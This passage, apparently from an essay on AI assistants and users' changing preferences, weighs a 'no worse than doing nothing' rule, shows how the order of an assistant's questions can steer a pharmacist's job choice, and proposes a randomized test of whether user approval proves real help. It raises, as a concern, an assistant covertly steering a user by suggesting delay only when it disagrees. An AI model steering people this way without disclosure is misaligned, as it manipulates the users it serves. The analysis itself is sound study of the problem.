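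One way to try to avoid choosing among a person's changing preferences is a rule from Carroll and colleagues, under which an assistant may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that this rule would often leave the assistant doing nothing. But a weaker rule requires a view about which changes in a person are improvements, and they accept that their framework does not supply one. They also note that limiting influence can be the wrong aim for someone with an addiction, who may need help to change.

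The problem also affects assistants that only ask questions. If query theory is right, the order of the questions may affect which job the pharmacist chooses. Suggesting that she wait until Friday, without asking anything, influences her less. But an assistant that suggests waiting only when it disagrees with her request would still be steering her, so she would need to know when and why it suggests waiting.

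Before letting assistants guide people's decisions, developers could randomly assign people to assistants that raise the same considerations in different orders. Each group might tend to choose the option favored by the considerations its assistant raised first. If so, high approval in every group a year later would not show that any of the assistants had helped people choose better.
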